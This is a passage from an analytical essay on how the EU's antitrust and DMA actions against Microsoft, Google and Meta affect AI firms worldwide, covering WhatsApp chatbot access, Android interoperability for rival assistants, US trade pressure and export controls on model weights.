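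Google called this the largest fall in quality in its search engine's history and said that earlier DMA changes had cut free direct-booking traffic to European businesses by 30%. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that all the figures behind the warning come from Google. The company has an obvious interest in making the rule look harmful, though hotels may well lose visitors to booking sites. While Google was still testing the changes, the European Commission had described some of them as substantial progress.

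Google's senior vice-president Nick Fox said of the new layout, "Users outside the EU will not be impacted by these changes," according to Foo's *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*. Google said in July it was considering an appeal against the finding, according to PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026).

The principle has spread more readily among legislators. Japan's 2024 law on smartphone software, fully in force since December 2025, prohibits designated search engines from favouring their own services without justification. A 2024 British law lets the competition authority impose similar requirements on individual firms. India published a draft law with a comparable ban in 2024 but did not enact it. In the United States, a Senate committee approved a bill against self-preferencing in 2022, but the full Senate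 did not vote on it. These texts show the EU's influence on what governments consider, although Britain and Japan had done long studies of their own.

### Bradford's claim against the record

In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford wrote that the EU often dictates how dominant companies behave worldwide. The table shows where Microsoft and Google applied each change.

| Change | Where the company applied it |
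|---|---|
| Windows without the media player (2005) | Europe, and South Korea under a separate Korean order |
| Disclosure of server protocols (2004–2008) | Worldwide, with an American decree also in force |
| Browser choice screen (2010) | EEA |
| Auction for shopping results (2017) | EEA, Britain and Switzerland |
| Office suites without Teams (2023–2025) | Europe first, then worldwide |
| New search layout under the DMA (2026) | EU |

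Only two of the six changes went worldwide, and one of those had American help. Six changes by two companies are too few to establish a general rate, but "often" looks too strong for orders on conduct. Intel, the other example in *Exporting Standards*, adds little support for the claim. It settled with its rival AMD in 2009 and with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2010, so any worldwide change in its discounts could have several causes. In 2022 the General Court also annulled much of the EU decision against Intel.

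Bradford has since qualified the claim. In chapter 4 of her 2020 book, also called *The Brussels Effect*, she accepts that companies can sometimes behave differently in different markets, which limits the effect in competition cases.

The two changes that spread were awkward to divide by region, and Microsoft could extend them without giving up much money because it had already written the protocol documentation and could still sell Teams separately. Google, by contrast, can easily show Europeans a different page, and favouring its own services remains profitable everywhere else.

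## What the cases imply for EU leverage over AI firms

Most forecasts of the EU's influence over AI worldwide rely on data protection law, product-safety law or Bradford's general theory. They rely little on the antitrust cases, even though these cases give more direct evidence about how dominant companies respond to an order.

### What researchers expected

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, came closest to a forecast about competition law. Most of their study concerns the risk-based AI Act, then still a draft. They discussed the DMA only briefly and presented their view of it as a hypothesis. They expected much of the law to have a weak de facto effect outside the EU, because a company can cheaply vary its prices or terms by country and may earn a lot from the prohibited conduct where it remains legal. They thought the effect on mergers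 might be significant, however, because the Commission can veto them. That power comes from merger control, and the DMA only requires gatekeepers to report planned acquisitions.

The part of Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast about conduct fits what Microsoft and Google did, but they did not derive it from those cases. Their three case studies cover data protection, product liability and product safety, and for mergers they cite Bradford's 2020 book. The antitrust record therefore gives their forecast some new support. The part about mergers remains largely untested in AI, since the Commission blocked none of the AI deals described earlier.

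They were more confident about the AI Act, because some of its requirements apply early in development. If a rule changes a basic feature of a system, a developer that wants a non-compliant version for other countries has to maintain two versions from then on, so selling the European version everywhere may be cheaper. Competition remedies usually apply much later, to contracts, prices or what appears on a screen, where a second version costs little. On this reasoning, the EU is more likely to change AI worldwide through rules about how developers build models than through orders about how companies distribute them.

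Alex Engler expected less from the AI Act. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Engler predicted a strong effect on AI inside manufactured products, because separate production lines are expensive, and on platforms whose users are connected across borders, such as LinkedIn. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from the whole network, so it could hardly follow EU rules for Europeans alone. A firm that builds a separate hiring model for each client could limit its compliance to where the rules apply. Engler cited the General Data Protection Regulation as a precedent and took the worldwide spread of consent notices as proof of its influence. Frankenreiter's finding that few American websites gave everyone the European standard of protection makes that precedent look weaker.

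Marco Almada and Anca Radu raised a different doubt in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024). They argued that the AI Act borrows its method from product-safety law, which is poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights, so the Act's spread abroad could work against the EU's own aims. Their argument has little to do with antitrust, and Bradford's recent warnings about AI and technology policy also concern regulation in general. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Bradford, Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone described the Commission's turn towards deregulation as a danger to the EU's global influence.

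### WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach customers on WhatsApp. The Commission opened an investigation in December. From 15 January 2026 only Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained. In February the Commission warned Meta that it might impose interim measures, which are temporary orders issued before an investigation ends. Meta readmitted its rivals in March but charged them a fee.

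On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms, including free access, within five working days. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives the reasoning. Meta appeared to dominate the EEA market for consumer messaging apps, and it had closed an interface it built for other companies and previously kept open to them. The fee had the same effect in practice as the ban. The Commission also thought the damage to competition could become irreparable before it finished the case.

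In 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case about Google's Android Auto, that a dominant firm can abuse its position by refusing access to a platform built for others, even if rivals could survive without it. The Commission could therefore act more easily than if Meta had built the interface only for itself.

The Commission rarely imposes interim measures. Before the Meta order, it had last done so in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom. The Meta order came less than eight months after the new policy, while the Microsoft investigation had taken five years. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the order will last until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, and that half the complainants were American AI companies. The order therefore protects some American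 AI firms from another, so it is hard to describe as simple protectionism.

Meta risks daily penalties and a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys the order. It said it would appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", as Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. The objection has some force, because an airline or a shop still has to pay for a service that OpenAI gets free. But Meta had offered AI companies those terms until it changed its policy. The Commission, which published its full decision in October, had rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressure justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

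The order protects access to users in Europe, and Meta had already shown that it could treat countries separately. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority told Meta to suspend the ban, according to Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third-party AI chatbots on WhatsApp*. In January, 9to5Mac quoted WhatsApp terms that exempted users with Italian or Brazilian phone numbers from the ban. Meta introduced its fees in markets where it was "legally required" to admit AI providers, according to a copy of its notice in ChatArchitect's *New pricing policy for AI providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform*.

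Meta's developer page *WhatsApp Business Platform* lists the charges by country code. Access to Italian users became free on 13 May 2026 and access to Turkish users on 15 October, while the entry for Brazil shows charges from 11 March with no end date. The EU order does not cover Türkiye. A Turkish legal requirement is a more likely explanation for the free access there than a voluntary extension, because Meta's policy was to admit AI providers where it had to.

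The WhatsApp case is evidence against the idea that connected platforms will apply EU rules everywhere. WhatsApp connects people across borders as much as LinkedIn does, but Meta can tell from a phone number which access terms to apply. Engler's prediction may still hold for a rule that changes a model trained on the whole network's data, whereas the WhatsApp order changes only who may use an interface and at what price.

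Brazil's competition authority, CADE, acted five months before the Commission's order. In November 2025, two AI companies, Luzia and Zapia, asked it to intervene. On 12 January 2026 it opened an inquiry and suspended the new WhatsApp terms while it examined them (CADE, 2026). Meta appealed, arguing among other things that chatbots could overload its systems, but lost. It then argued that CADE had prohibited only exclusion and that a reasonable fee was allowed. CADE refused to treat payment as compliance (Baumert, 2026, *Meta's chatbot pricing solution fails Brazil CADE's test*) and upheld a daily fine. The Commission reached the same view on payment that month.

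Brazil acted before the Commission issued its order, so it could not have copied that order, although CADE may have known of the Italian decision and the Commission's investigation. Meta made exceptions in Brazil because of a Brazilian order, so they are not a de facto effect of EU law either. The episode looks more like the mutual borrowing among regulators that Crum describes.

### Android and Google's search data

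On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted two decisions specifying how Google must meet its existing duties under the DMA. The first requires Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android as its own assistant, Gemini. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. The decision covers 11 features, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Users will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice, let it read what is on the screen, and have it order food through another app. Rivals will also be able to run their own models on the phone under the same conditions as Google's own models.

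Google must provide this access for free, including on phones from other manufacturers, by 1 August 2027. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words simultaneously.

The second decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines from January 2027, for a price set by a formula. Rivals can use the data to improve their own results. Chatbots that offer search also qualify, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The decisions are binding, but they carry no fines because they only specify what Google must do. The Commission would have to open a separate case to punish Google for not complying.

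On 28 September, Google asked the General Court to annul the Android decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. The company says that rival services can already work with Android, and that the order on search data would expose people's searches without enough protection or their consent, as Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported. The concern about consent is reasonable, since people's searches can reveal their illnesses or debts even without their names. The Commission requires several layers of anonymisation and lets Google assess whether a recipient poses serious security or privacy risks.

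By early December 2026 neither deadline had arrived, so Google had made no change under these decisions that it could extend to other countries. Android will be a useful test of whether it does so. Google develops the operating system for the whole world, and once it has built the access for Europe, offering it elsewhere should take little extra engineering. But Gemini would then lose its advantage on phones everywhere, which gives Google a strong reason to switch the access on only in Europe. Apple did something similar with rival app stores, allowing them on iPhones in the EU in 2024 and in Japan in 2025, where a new law required it, but not in the United States.

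In September 2025, after the Justice Department had won a monopoly case against Google, a federal judge in Washington also ordered the company to share some search data with qualified competitors. Google appealed that order too. If it eventually shares data on both continents, it will be as hard to tell how much was due to the EU as it was with Microsoft's server protocols.

The Commission is also extending the ban on self-preferencing to AI-generated answers. When it fined Google in July, it noted that the company had proposed ways to apply the decision to AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and to its chatbot-like AI Mode. The Commission says talks on those proposals will continue.

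Each decision binds only the company it names. Apple told the Commission that the Android measures had no legal effect on it, and that applying them to the iPhone would be incompatible with how it designs products. The same DMA article applies to Apple, but the Commission would have to work out the details again for Apple.

### The case that the EU's leverage has shrunk

The EU may have less power over AI firms than its past enforcement suggests, because American companies and their government now have more ways to resist. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he believes discriminate against American technology companies. The following month the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology, and Trump then threatened a trade investigation. In December the US Trade Representative named European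 companies, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, as possible targets for retaliation. The Commission therefore has to consider the cost to European exporters as well as the merits of a case.

The Commission has continued to issue decisions, but threats can still soften or delay them. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) shows that the Android measures became milder between the April draft and the final version in July. Most deadlines moved from early 2027 to August, and Google now has to provide most of its progress reports for publication only if the Commission asks for them. Rivals will also need certification to use five features, including those that let an assistant act inside other apps.

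Outside bodies can grant the certification, but Google approves those bodies. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper must not choose who benefits from access. Security may explain the Commission's change of position better than pressure from Washington, since an assistant that can read messages and spend money carries greater risks than a pair of headphones, but the decision does not establish which mattered more.

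Companies can also withhold individual products from the EU. On 8 June 2026 Apple blamed the DMA for delaying its new AI version of Siri there, and the Commission rejected the accusation (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). The option to withhold a single product weakens Bradford's argument from market size, which assumes that a firm must either comply or give up the whole European market. In the worked example from the first section, leaving Europe cost the firm 20. Suppose a single AI feature would earn 1 of that 20 and making it comply would cost 2. The firm is then better off withholding the feature and keeping the other 19.

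The EU has also begun to loosen some of its own rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months and changing data protection law. Strict regulation is one of Bradford's conditions, so a weaker AI Act would have less influence outside the EU. The proposal would not change the Commission's powers over mergers and abuse of dominance, so it weakens forecasts based on the AI Act more than inferences from the antitrust cases.

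Dependence on American suppliers is harder for the EU to fix. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud market, and European governments and companies run much of their work on these services. The Commission can fine a cloud provider, but it can't easily threaten to exclude one that hospitals and ministries need. In Bradford's theory, access to European customers is something companies want from the EU, but the companies also have leverage when those customers have few alternatives.

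### Why companies still comply

None of these companies has left Europe. Google changed its search layout there despite its objections. It also changed its terms for app developers who want to direct customers to offers outside its app store, a change the European Commission called good progress. Apple still sells iPhones in the EU, though without the new Siri. Its earlier set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, reached European iPhones in spring 2025, several months after the American release. Such delays hurt European users, but the eventual release suggests that Apple did not want to give up the market for long.

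Meta and Google have mostly resisted by going to court and by offering the smallest change that might satisfy the Commission. Meta, for example, offered its fee after the Commission's warning, and accepting it would have left the ban largely intact. A regulator without the staff to examine the fee, or the power to threaten fines of up to 10% of turnover, might have closed the case.

The orders against Meta and Google are good evidence that the EU can still make dominant firms change their conduct in Europe. They are much weaker evidence about firms that mainly develop AI models, because Meta and Google became subject to them through a messaging app, an operating system and a search engine that were already dominant. An AI developer without a comparable position would not be liable for abuse of dominance, however capable its models were.

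### The power of a home government

The American government can control what its AI companies supply to foreign customers, even when those customers' own governments would allow the sale. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

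An export control could also produce non-divisibility. If Washington forbade a company to let foreign nationals use a model, wherever they lived, the company would need to know each user's citizenship. Billing addresses and phone numbers would not be enough, because they show where customers are and are weak evidence of citizenship. If the company could not check every user, the only safe way to comply would be to withdraw the model from everyone, including Americans. The rule would then have a worldwide effect for the same technical reason that Bradford gives for EU rules. If the company later found a way to verify citizenship, it could restore access for Americans only.

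Washington could enforce such a rule without a large market of foreign customers, because the company's offices, staff and often its data centres are in the United States. An American company would be in a similar position to merging firms that need clearance from two authorities. It would need US permission to export a model and would have to follow EU rules to sell it in Europe, so either side could keep the model off the European market. If Washington refused, the Commission would have no practical way to make the company supply it.
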